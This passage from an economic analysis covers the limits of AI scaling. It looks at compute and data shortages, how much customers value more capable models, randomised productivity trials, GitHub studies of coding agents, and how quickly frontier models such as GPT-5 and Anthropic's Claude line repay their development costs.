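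A data shortage can therefore become a compute shortage. Using compute to replace human data works best where a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model to reason with an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human data, which led to trillions of generated tokens. This approach works less well where solutions are hard to verify, and Epoch AI warns that models may be unable to generate examples of abilities they have not already learned. Developers will then have to pay people for the missing material, such as hard problems with checkable answers or code in less common programming languages. Epoch AI expects such specialist data to become more valuable as scaling continues.

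### How longer waits discourage investment

Larger projects take longer to finish, even when every input is for sale, and Epoch AI argues that this alone will slow the growth of compute. Nobody knows what a much larger system would earn, and a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if it earned too little. Investors therefore prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see what each step earns before paying for the next. But each step takes longer than the last to start earning money, because a larger order requires a new data centre, then a power plant, and eventually a chip factory.

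| Investment by one developer | What has to happen | Time from decision to use |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Expand a chip factory | About 2 years |
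| About $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay, though it considers four months plausible. Investors have to commit money earlier, when the product's market is harder to predict, and wait longer for evidence that might justify investing more. This can slow spending even if the larger system would have been very profitable. Epoch AI valued OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the accumulated delays would push it back to about 2035.

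Spending has not slowed in this way so far. OpenAI's $50 billion commitment for 2026 is nearly four times its rate of spending on compute in mid-2025, which was about $13 billion a year. Higher chip prices may account for some of the increase, but investors were evidently willing to commit without waiting for the returns on the previous step. Epoch AI's argument depends on investors becoming more cautious as the sums grow. Epoch AI also acknowledges that better benchmarks could show a model's economic value before release, and that data centres can sometimes be built much faster. The first phase of xAI's Colossus data centre took 122 days.

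The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, to set a record in July 2026 that no site would clearly beat until the second half of 2027. It expected a return to trend around the start of 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million, but the fitted trend would be at about 5 million by then. Planned sites are also more likely to open late than early. The expected pause fits the argument that larger projects take longer, but doesn't show that doubts about returns caused it.

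Developers can delay the effect on training by moving compute from other uses. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if total compute grows more slowly. In another study, it found that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If training starts with a third of total compute and grows fivefold a year while the total grows 2.2-fold, it will use all the compute after about 16 months.

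No developer could put all its compute into one training run, because customers would have nothing to use and research would stop. Demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for the capacity to serve them, although Epoch AI considers its demand estimates highly uncertain. Customers would therefore probably have paid for the compute that a developer moves into training. A developer can still do a larger run during a shortage, but the full cost includes the sales it gives up.

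### When money cannot help in time

High-bandwidth memory is the clearest supply limit for 2027. One developer can outbid another for it, but together they cannot buy more than existing factories produce. The same will be true of advanced processors if AI chips come to use most of the world's wafers, since a new factory takes four to five years to build. Where a legal ban is in force, developers likewise cannot get a permit at any price. The supply of human writing on the web is even harder to expand, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by only about half by 2030.

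More spending can remove most of these limits in the long run, but only if it comes early enough. To open a factory in 2030, a company has to commit to it in 2025 or 2026 and believe that the demand will still be there. If memory makers build too little because they or their lenders doubt that AI will be profitable, developers could face a shortage years later that higher prices can't quickly relieve.

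## What a more capable model is worth to its buyers

Whoever pays for a new data centre or memory factory is betting that customers will pay more for better models. But equal gains on a capability index need not bring equal gains in revenue, because customers pay for finished work. A company that uses a model to sort its incoming email gains nothing from a better one once the sorting is nearly perfect, while one that wants to hand over a week of programming may have no use for any model until a much better one arrives.

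### Reliability and the cost of checking

In an invented example, correct work on a task is worth $100 to the buyer, an undetected error costs $1,000, and a check that catches every error costs $60. If the model succeeds with probability p, each attempt is worth 100p − 60 dollars with a check and 100p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars without one, before subtracting the price of the model.

| Success rate | Value with a check | Value without a check |
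|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20 | −$120 |
| 90% | $30 | −$10 |
| 95% | $35 | $45 |
| 99% | $39 | $89 |
| 99.9% | $39.90 | $98.90 |

Below 60% reliability, the buyer has no use for the model. From 60% to 94%, the buyer should check everything, and each extra percentage point is worth $1. Above 94%, the expected loss from errors is smaller than the cost of checking, so the buyer can use the model's output unchecked, and each extra point is worth $11. At 99.9%, a perfect model would add only another $1.10. Other tasks have other thresholds, so total demand will rise more smoothly than any one buyer's.

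Long tasks make small differences in reliability matter more. If a task has ten steps and every one must succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the whole task about 60% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes about 90% of the time. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turn this calculation round to find the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate q. With an error rate of ε per step, the number of steps is

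n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε.

A model with a 5% chance of error at each step can complete a task of about 14 steps half the time, and a model with a 1% chance can complete one of about 69 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete at the same success rate.

The Chinchilla scaling law implies that halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the formula implies time horizons grow about 1.5-fold a year. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that they had doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold a year. Errors are evidently less damaging in real tasks than in a chain of independent steps, because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it. Post-training may also reduce errors on useful work faster than the average error in predicting text falls. Buyers may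 therefore gain more from each increase in compute than the scaling law alone suggests.

### What the cheaper model leaves to charge for

A developer can't charge the full value of its model if the buyer has an alternative. In the invented task, a 99% reliable model is worth $44 more per attempt than a 95% reliable one. If a rival sells the 95% model for $1, the developer can charge at most $45 for the better model, although its work is worth $89. Once a rival also reaches 99%, the premium disappears, even though the model is as useful to the buyer as before.

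Models differ widely in price. In the test of data-work agents described earlier, GPT-6 Astra cost about $8.40 more per task than GLM, so it is worth buying only if its better answers add at least that much value. They easily do if they save an analyst half an hour, but not on a task that both models do well.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that a capability that appears at the frontier will probably be widely available within a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer. A developer would then struggle to keep a market advantage without building better models or competing on services such as integration with other software. This limits what it can earn from any one model, but it also means that its revenue would shrink if it stopped improving its models. A developer deciding whether to build the next model should therefore compare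 the revenue it would bring with the shrinking revenue of the old model, not with what the developer earns today.

### Trials with translators and consultants

Two randomised trials by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, measured how much more professionals get done with models trained on more compute. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 professional translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each received one of 13 models or no AI. They translated one text without help and then five more, each of which took about ten minutes without AI. Three experienced translators graded the results, and a high grade earned a $2 bonus.

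Translators who had any model took 31% less time on average, 414 seconds instead of 601. With each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, they took 12.3% less time, received grades 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale, and earned 16.1% more per minute. The time saving from each tenfold increase was much larger for slower translators (21.1%) than for faster ones (4.9%), so a customer whose staff are already fast would have less reason to pay for a model trained with more compute.

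The second trial covered more varied work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or a control group. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing an experiment and making slides. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for good work. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, or by 146% with bonuses included.

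Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a cut of about 6%, but this estimate is weak, because a result at least this large would turn up about 31% of the time even if compute made no difference. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but that split is uncertain for the same reason.

When the models did the analytical and writing tasks alone, their grades for quality rose by about half a point out of seven for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they used, so they improved the drafts of weak models and made those of strong models worse. A buyer whose employees work with the model may therefore pay for a better one and get none of the extra quality. Getting it would mean letting the model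 work alone, but a buyer considering that needs to know how often the model fails badly, which average grades don't show.

If the 6% is right, it gives a rough idea of what larger models would have to earn. Suppose a professional's time costs $50 an hour and she spends 1,000 hours a year on such tasks. A model trained with ten times the compute would save her 60 hours a year, worth $3,000. If a frontier run costs $500 million, the larger run would cost an extra $4.5 billion.1.5 million such users could cover that in a year if they paid the full value of the time saved and cost nothing to serve. The next tenfold increase in compute would cost another $45 billion and save each user 6% of the remaining 940 hours, worth about $2,800. Under the same assumptions, covering it in a year would take 16 million users, because the extra cost grows tenfold while the saving per user barely changes.

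The trials probably understate what current models are worth. Merali gave participants a chat window with little access to tools, so he could not test agents that carry out a task themselves. Gains on tasks that required several steps in other software were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### More code, few more releases

Software developers have used agents with full access to their tools, and many developers do their work in public view. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting an AI tool with the output of a similarly active developer one year earlier.

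In the study, autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches, brought the total increase to 140%. Autonomous agents, which take on a whole task and return the result, brought it to 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

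| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |

A pull request asks other developers to review a change and merge it into the project. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to work that people still have to do at each stage. In their model, if a tool multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

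[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the one before it, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so ρ is −3. Even if A were infinite, the next stage would then grow by only 59%, because 0.25^(−1/3) is about 1.59. After all five stages between a line of code and a release, the increase would be about 9%. The observed increase was 10%, so autocomplete had already delivered about all that the fitted model allows. A better AI model that only writes code faster would add almost nothing to releases.

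Agents can avoid this limit by doing some of the later work themselves. Autonomous agents increased pull requests by 72% and commits by 34%. The value of the next model may therefore depend more on whether it can review and integrate code than on how well it writes it.

The study was not a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a widely used tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. That is well below the 109% increase for supervised agents, but it suggests that timing could explain some of the effect. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where saving time can be valuable even if nothing is released.

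Consumers have shown little demand for the extra software. More new apps appeared in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of those stores or on the download site SourceForge. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Either way, a developer who earns nothing from an extra app has little reason to pay more for the model that wrote it.

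### Whether the frontier keeps its lead

Even when a better model is clearly worth more, its developer can charge a premium only while cheaper models lag behind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of higher spending will eventually fade. They compare a frontier developer whose training budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. They use a Chinchilla-type scaling law, with compute C measured in operations:

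L(C) = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

If both start with compute C₀, the difference between their losses after t years is

ΔL = A[(g_a·g_h)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_a·g_h·g_i)^t·C₀]^(−α).

A is 1070 and α is 0.155, while g_a, g_h and g_i are the yearly growth factors of algorithms, hardware and investment. At first the frontier model pulls ahead. But both losses are falling towards the same floor of 1.7, and the frontier model runs out of room sooner. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the largest gap:

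t = ln[ln(g_a·g_h·g_i) / ln(g_a·g_h)] / (α·ln g_i).

With these values the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, by which time the frontier run would cost $113 trillion. Nobody could pay that, so spending would have to slow long before the gap closed, and the slowdown would help the cheaper model catch up.

Gundlach and colleagues expect faster convergence for people who only use models, because the model size that a fixed budget can run has been growing about ninefold a year. They also found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. When they grouped models by size instead of price, the gap looked constant or growing.

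A year later all three returned to the question with Fogelson and Brown, and made the conclusion conditional. Fogelson and colleagues treat performance as a function P(C) that never falls as compute grows. They call it a meek metric if, for any growth rates b > a > 1,

P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞.

Every metric with an upper bound is meek, because both developers approach the same maximum. Scores on a test marked from 0 to 100% will therefore converge in the long run whatever happens to the underlying ability, so the MMLU-Pro result doesn't show whether the frontier's advantage is disappearing. A metric without an upper bound is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, given a mild condition on its shape. This threshold is a double logarithm because log(b^t·C₀) and log(a^t·C₀) both grow in proportion to t. Their ratio approaches log b / log a, so the difference between their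 logarithms approaches a constant. Few useful measures grow so slowly. Time horizon, for example, is inversely proportional to the error per step, so as the error approaches zero, both the time horizon and the frontier's lead keep growing.

Both results can come from the same pair of models. Fogelson and colleagues assume that a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer both start at GPT-4 in March 2023, and that the second follows METR's trend at about 55% of the speed. Their constants give the following figures, which they offer as an illustration, not a forecast.

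| Years after GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 38 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

A buyer with a steady supply of one-hour tasks would pay a lot extra for the frontier model in 2028 but almost nothing extra in 2033. The frontier model's lead would still be larger than ever for someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project.

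An unbounded metric makes the lead last, but doesn't necessarily make it profitable. In this example, the frontier developer's investment triples every year and its time horizon grows 3.3-fold. If revenue rose in proportion to the horizon, it would roughly keep pace with investment. If it rose with the square root of the horizon, it would grow only 1.8-fold a year and soon fall behind. The square root may be more accurate for many buyers, because they can split a long project into shorter tasks and have an employee check each one. Few companies have a single job to hand over that would take a person 14,000 working hours, or about seven years.

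Some buyers will pay for the best model even when its lead is tiny. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. Even if two models' scores converge on every test, the slightly better one still gets all the revenue from that contract.

### GPT-4.5 and the smaller models that beat it

GPT-4.5 is the best-known case of a larger model that was not valuable enough to keep offering. OpenAI released it in early 2025 and later discontinued it, although its gains matched the scaling laws. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other to estimate how performance should rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and performed at least as well as that trend predicted.

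Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Larger models generally cost more to run, so if that was true, customers who wanted code had little reason to pay for GPT-4.5. He was not reporting sales.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. At the time, post-training was the cheaper way to get the abilities customers wanted. GPT-4.5 is therefore good evidence that buyers won't pay for size alone, but it does little to show that they won't pay for capability. Epoch AI did not expect the fall in training compute to last.

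### Revenue per point of capability

Revenue has so far risen about as fast as the cost of capability. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion to more than $20 billion in 2025, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising about 15 points a year. Each point therefore came with roughly $0.9 billion of new annual revenue, an increase of about 8%. The cost of the largest training run rises about 9% per point if compute grows fivefold a year. Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year, or about 17% per point.

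This comparison overstates how much better models added to revenue, because revenue also grew as people heard of the products and companies found uses for abilities that older models already had. It doesn't subtract the cost of serving customers, which leaves only part of the revenue to pay for training. It also doesn't show what a developer would have earned if it had kept selling its old model.

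The GitHub data come closer to isolating the effect of a better model. Demirer and colleagues separately examined developers who had adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The increase in their commits shrank and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. These developers had been using the same tool for months, so the new model is a more likely cause than growing familiarity. But commits are several stages away from a software release, and further from anything Claude Code's buyers could sell.

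## How long a frontier model earns and whether it repays its development

A more capable model brings in extra revenue only until a better or cheaper one takes its customers. Its commercial lifespan is the period in which it earns most of its revenue. Whether it repays its development cost depends on how much it earns each month and how long that lifespan is.

### Each model as a separate company

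Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that an AI company can lose more money every year even though each of its models makes money. He gave an example in a 2025 conversation with John Collison, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, which Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes at length. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. That same year, it spends $1 billion on the model's successor.

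| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Spending on next year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

If each model were a separate company, the first two models would each have doubled the money invested in them. The firm that owns them loses more each year because it is always paying to develop a model that costs ten times as much as the one it is selling.

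Dubach points out that the example depends on two assumptions. Each model has to bring in revenue of about twice its training cost, and customers have to value each improvement enough to maintain that ratio as costs rise tenfold. The $10 billion model would therefore have to bring in $20 billion. The example also leaves out the cost of serving customers, which weakens the first assumption. At a gross margin of 50%, the $200 million in revenue would leave $100 million, just enough to cover the training cost. At any lower margin, the model would lose money too.

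Amodei repeated the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, this time including serving costs. In this version, a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

Suppose a model costs D to develop and earns a gross profit of r·D, while its successor costs g·D. The company makes money that year if r is greater than g. In the later example r is 3 and g is 10, so the company loses money. If costs grew only 2.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for frontier training runs since 2016, the company would make a profit on the same model's earnings. A company can therefore lose money even when its models are very profitable. But r describes a model that has already been sold, and the decision to train the next model depends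 on what the next model will earn.

### How fast a model pays back

The simplest estimate of the payback time is

T = D / (m·R),

where D is the development cost, m the gross margin and R the monthly revenue. A model that costs $5 billion and brings in $1 billion a month pays back in 10 months at a 50% margin and in about 6 months at 85%. If a rival overtakes it after eight months and its customers leave, it repays its cost at the higher margin but not at the lower one.

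Customers rarely all leave at once. If revenue falls by a fraction δ each month, the payback time becomes

T = ln[1 − δD/(m·R)] / ln(1 − δ).

The model never pays back if δD is at least as large as m·R, because total gross profit then never reaches the development cost. For the same $5 billion model, starting at $1 billion a month:

| Monthly fall in revenue | Payback at a 50% margin | Payback at an 85% margin |
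|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5.9 months |
| 5% | 13.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 10% | Never | 8.4 months |
| 15% | Never | 13.2 months |

A frontier model with a high margin recovers most of its development cost in the first few months, so whether it repays that cost in full depends much less on how quickly customers leave.

### What GPT-5 earned in four months

Epoch AI and Exponential View, a technology newsletter, tested Amodei's argument on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) counts everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December.

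OpenAI took in an estimated $6 billion over those four months and spent an estimated $4 billion on inference. Its gross margin was therefore about 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%. It also spent about $1 billion on staff outside research, $0.5 billion on sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion on legal, office and administrative costs. After these expenses it roughly broke even, excluding research costs and the roughly one-fifth of revenue it paid Microsoft under an older agreement.

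Research and development cost far more than the $2 billion of gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's research spending at $15 billion in 2025, with about $5 billion of that spent between the release of its o3 model in April and GPT-5 in August. At $1.5 billion of revenue a month and a margin of about a third, repaying $5 billion would take about ten months, but GPT-5 had only four months to earn that much. They conclude that developing and running GPT-5 lost money over its life, though they don't consider it a bad investment, since it helped OpenAI attract customers and raise money for later models.

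These figures come from a March 2026 revision, in which Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs after receiving new information and lowered their marketing estimate by excluding the compute used to serve free users. They also checked whether adding GPT-5.2 changes the result. By then the combined models had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against more than $7 billion in research costs. They thought another three months might be enough to break even, but at the latest monthly gross profit of $700 million, earning the remaining $3 billion would take more than four months.

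The journalist Ed Zitron has since made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, almost exactly what the study had assumed, and costs of $34 billion. The study's cost estimates for the year total roughly $31 billion, including Microsoft's share, so it probably did not make GPT-5 look worse by overstating OpenAI's costs.

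The result depends on how one counts the cost of serving free users, which was 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending. Without that cost, gross profit would have been a little under $4 billion, which still doesn't cover the research. Excluding it is also generous to OpenAI, because the company finds many of its paying customers through free use.

Deciding which research to charge to GPT-5 is harder. The earlier o1 model probably contributed to its reasoning, and work on GPT-5 will help later models. Suppose half of each generation's research carries over to the next. GPT-5 would then be charged for only $2.5 billion of its own $5 billion, plus half of what OpenAI spent on research in the four months before that. Research spending was growing 2.3-fold a year, so the added half is about $1.9 billion. The total charge falls only to $4.4 billion, still more than twice the gross profit. The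 reduction would be larger if budgets grew faster, because the earlier spending would be smaller relative to GPT-5's.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published much better data in October 2026 in the prospectus for its planned share offering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the rows for free access and training.

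| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Gross margin | 12% | 85% |
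| Margin after partner fees and marketing | 2% | 66% |

At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Its gross margin improved very fast. It was −94% in 2024, and the company then hoped to reach 77% by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025).

Anthropic's 85% margin leaves out free users, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%. Counting them lowers it to about 81%, so most of the gap remains. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has far fewer free users to support. The figures also come from different periods, and OpenAI's margin may have risen since. The chip analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had served GPT-4 at a loss, but that both companies' newest models earn well over the $10–15 million that a megawatt of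 computing capacity costs. He put Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt.

With the same revenue but Anthropic's margin, GPT-5 would have repaid its $5 billion of research in about four months, almost exactly as long as it lasted.

Anthropic's models seem to have paid back faster than that. OnlyCFO (2026), a finance newsletter, calculates that the gross margin for the first half would fall to 55.5% if half of research and development counted as a cost of revenue. This implies that research and development cost about $9.7 billion in those six months. According to the prospectus, models released between April and September brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, or at least $13.6 billion. At an 85% margin, they earned about $11.5 billion in gross profit in three months, more than research and development cost in the first half. At the 66% margin left after partner fees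 and marketing, they earned about $9 billion, nearly enough to cover that cost.

This test is rough because some of the research behind those models was done earlier or later. But it supports Amodei's claim for Anthropic in 2026 about as clearly as the GPT-5 study contradicts it for OpenAI in 2025.

Part of the high margin comes from scarcity. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill barely changes when demand jumps. Revenue per dollar of compute, including training compute, rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Anthropic had bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs more per unit. It also warns investors that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

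Amodei had predicted something like this to Patel. He said a company has to buy compute before it knows what demand will be. If demand is higher than expected, customers use capacity meant for research and the company makes a profit, and if demand is lower, the company has plenty of compute for research but makes a loss. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 144% while its compute costs rose about 64%, and it made its first operating profit, $974 million. In the third quarter, its revenue rose 47% while its compute costs rose about 77%, and it lost $567 million.

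The second loss is weaker evidence than it seems. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes it partly to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme, without which the quarter would have been profitable. But the operating margin excluding those charges and employee share awards also fell, from 19% to 15%.

### What shortens a model's life

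New models bring in a large share of Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that its older models lose their value within months. OnlyCFO contrasts this with ordinary software companies, which can sell a product for several years after developing it. But in a company growing this fast, new models would bring in most of the revenue even if the old ones lost no customers.

Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from models released before April. If those models had earned the same amount in the third quarter, they would have made up 28% of revenue. Their actual share was below 20%, or less than $3.4 billion, so their revenue had fallen by at least 28% in six months. A 28% fall is about 5% a month, and at that rate the $5 billion model in the table above would still repay its development. The fall was faster if the older models' share was well below 20%. At a 5%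 share, they would have lost over 80% of their revenue, or about 25% a month.

A frontier model's earning period is short largely because its developer soon releases a successor. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July (Willison 2026) and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, so Opus 5 was the newest model in its line for only about two months. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cuts the cost of a task by about 40%, which leaves customers little reason to stay with the old model. But the customers who switched kept paying Anthropic. Existing business customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier, which suggests they don't leave whenever a model ages.

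The age of a model version can also overstate how quickly research loses its value. A company that releases small updates more often will report more of its revenue from recent versions, even if the expensive work behind them lasts just as long. Two products may even share a model, as Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 do, with different safeguards, according to Sacra.

Rivals are more dangerous to a developer because they also take its customers. Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's base model within three months. OpenAI responded with a "code red" effort that reportedly produced GPT-5.2. According to Sacra, many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after each release.

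Revenue seems to follow model quality. Willison quotes a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% within one quarter after a slow start to the year, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the same quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames weaker models, limits on how customers' data could be handled, and competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra can explain only part of the slowdown, because OpenAI did not begin releasing it until September. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code may also be approaching saturation. Price cuts took about another $600 million off third-quarter revenue. We therefore can't tell from the slowdown how much revenue Anthropic lost to better rivals.

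Open-weight models put a different kind of pressure on prices. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run the models and sell access. These hosts have no training costs to recover and can charge little more than the cost of serving the model. Dubach considers this the main gap in Amodei's argument. If an open model matches one that cost $10 billion after six months, the developer of the $10 billion model can charge a premium only until then. By the payback formula, recovering the $10 billion in that time would take about $2 billion of revenue a month at an 85% margin, or $3.3 billion at 50%.

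How soon open models match a frontier model depends on the task and the hardware. Epoch AI's estimate that frontier capabilities become widely available within a year refers partly to models small enough to run on a personal computer. Larger open models can catch up sooner. Some buyers have already switched part of their work to open models. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026.

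Frontier developers also help their competitors catch up. In distillation, one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Anthropic estimates that customers who break its terms of use bring in 5–7% of its revenue, and OnlyCFO believes that most of them are distilling its models. If Anthropic shut these customers out, it would lose that revenue, but its newest models might keep their lead for longer.

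### Whether stopping would reveal a profit

If models repay their cost and a developer loses money only because it is training the next one, it could apparently become profitable by not training that model. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Without its $9.7 billion of research and development spending, it would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion.

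Patel told Amodei that a developer that stopped improving its models would "make profit for two months" and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Anthropic seems to agree that it must keep improving its models. Its business plan relies on AI that helps build better AI, and according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

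Contracts would not hold customers for long. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about ten weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate. Its payments for compute would continue for years, so a fall in revenue could turn the profit into a loss quite quickly.

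But two months is probably too short. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, so if Mowshowitz is right that its models were relatively weak then, its customers tolerated this well. Companies that have built their software around Claude have to test and adapt that software before they switch to another model. But Anthropic kept releasing models that quarter, and customers may have stayed because they expected it to catch up. They would have less reason to stay with a company that had announced it would release no more models.

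If Anthropic stopped developing new models, its remaining earnings would depend on how quickly customers left. At third-quarter revenue and a 66% margin, it would earn about $3.7 billion a month before overheads. Those earnings would total about $75 billion if revenue then fell 5% a month, or about $15 billion if it fell 25% a month. Investors, who were paying for growth, had valued the company at $965 billion in May, about 13 times the larger total.

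The outcome could be different if every frontier developer stopped at once, for example because none of them could finance a larger run. No frontier developer would then overtake another, and customers would still need the existing models. Open-weight developers would probably continue for a while, since they could approach the frontier without paying to advance it. Once they caught up, the leaders would have to compete on services instead of model quality.

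Amodei expects a milder outcome, in which developers keep training new models but stop increasing what they spend on each one. Compute is growing threefold a year, and he doesn't expect the economy to grow more than 10–20% a year even with very capable AI, so spending has to level off eventually. In the notation used earlier, g falls to about 1, and a company makes money if each model earns more gross profit than it cost.

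He illustrates this with a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for training. Customers pay it $150 billion, which leaves $50 billion in profit. Raising the share for training to 70% would cost another $20 billion and allow a run only 1.4 times as large. That would add about two index points at the earlier rate of 15 points for a 15-fold increase in effective compute. The same $20 billion spent on serving customers would support $60 billion of revenue, if there were enough demand.

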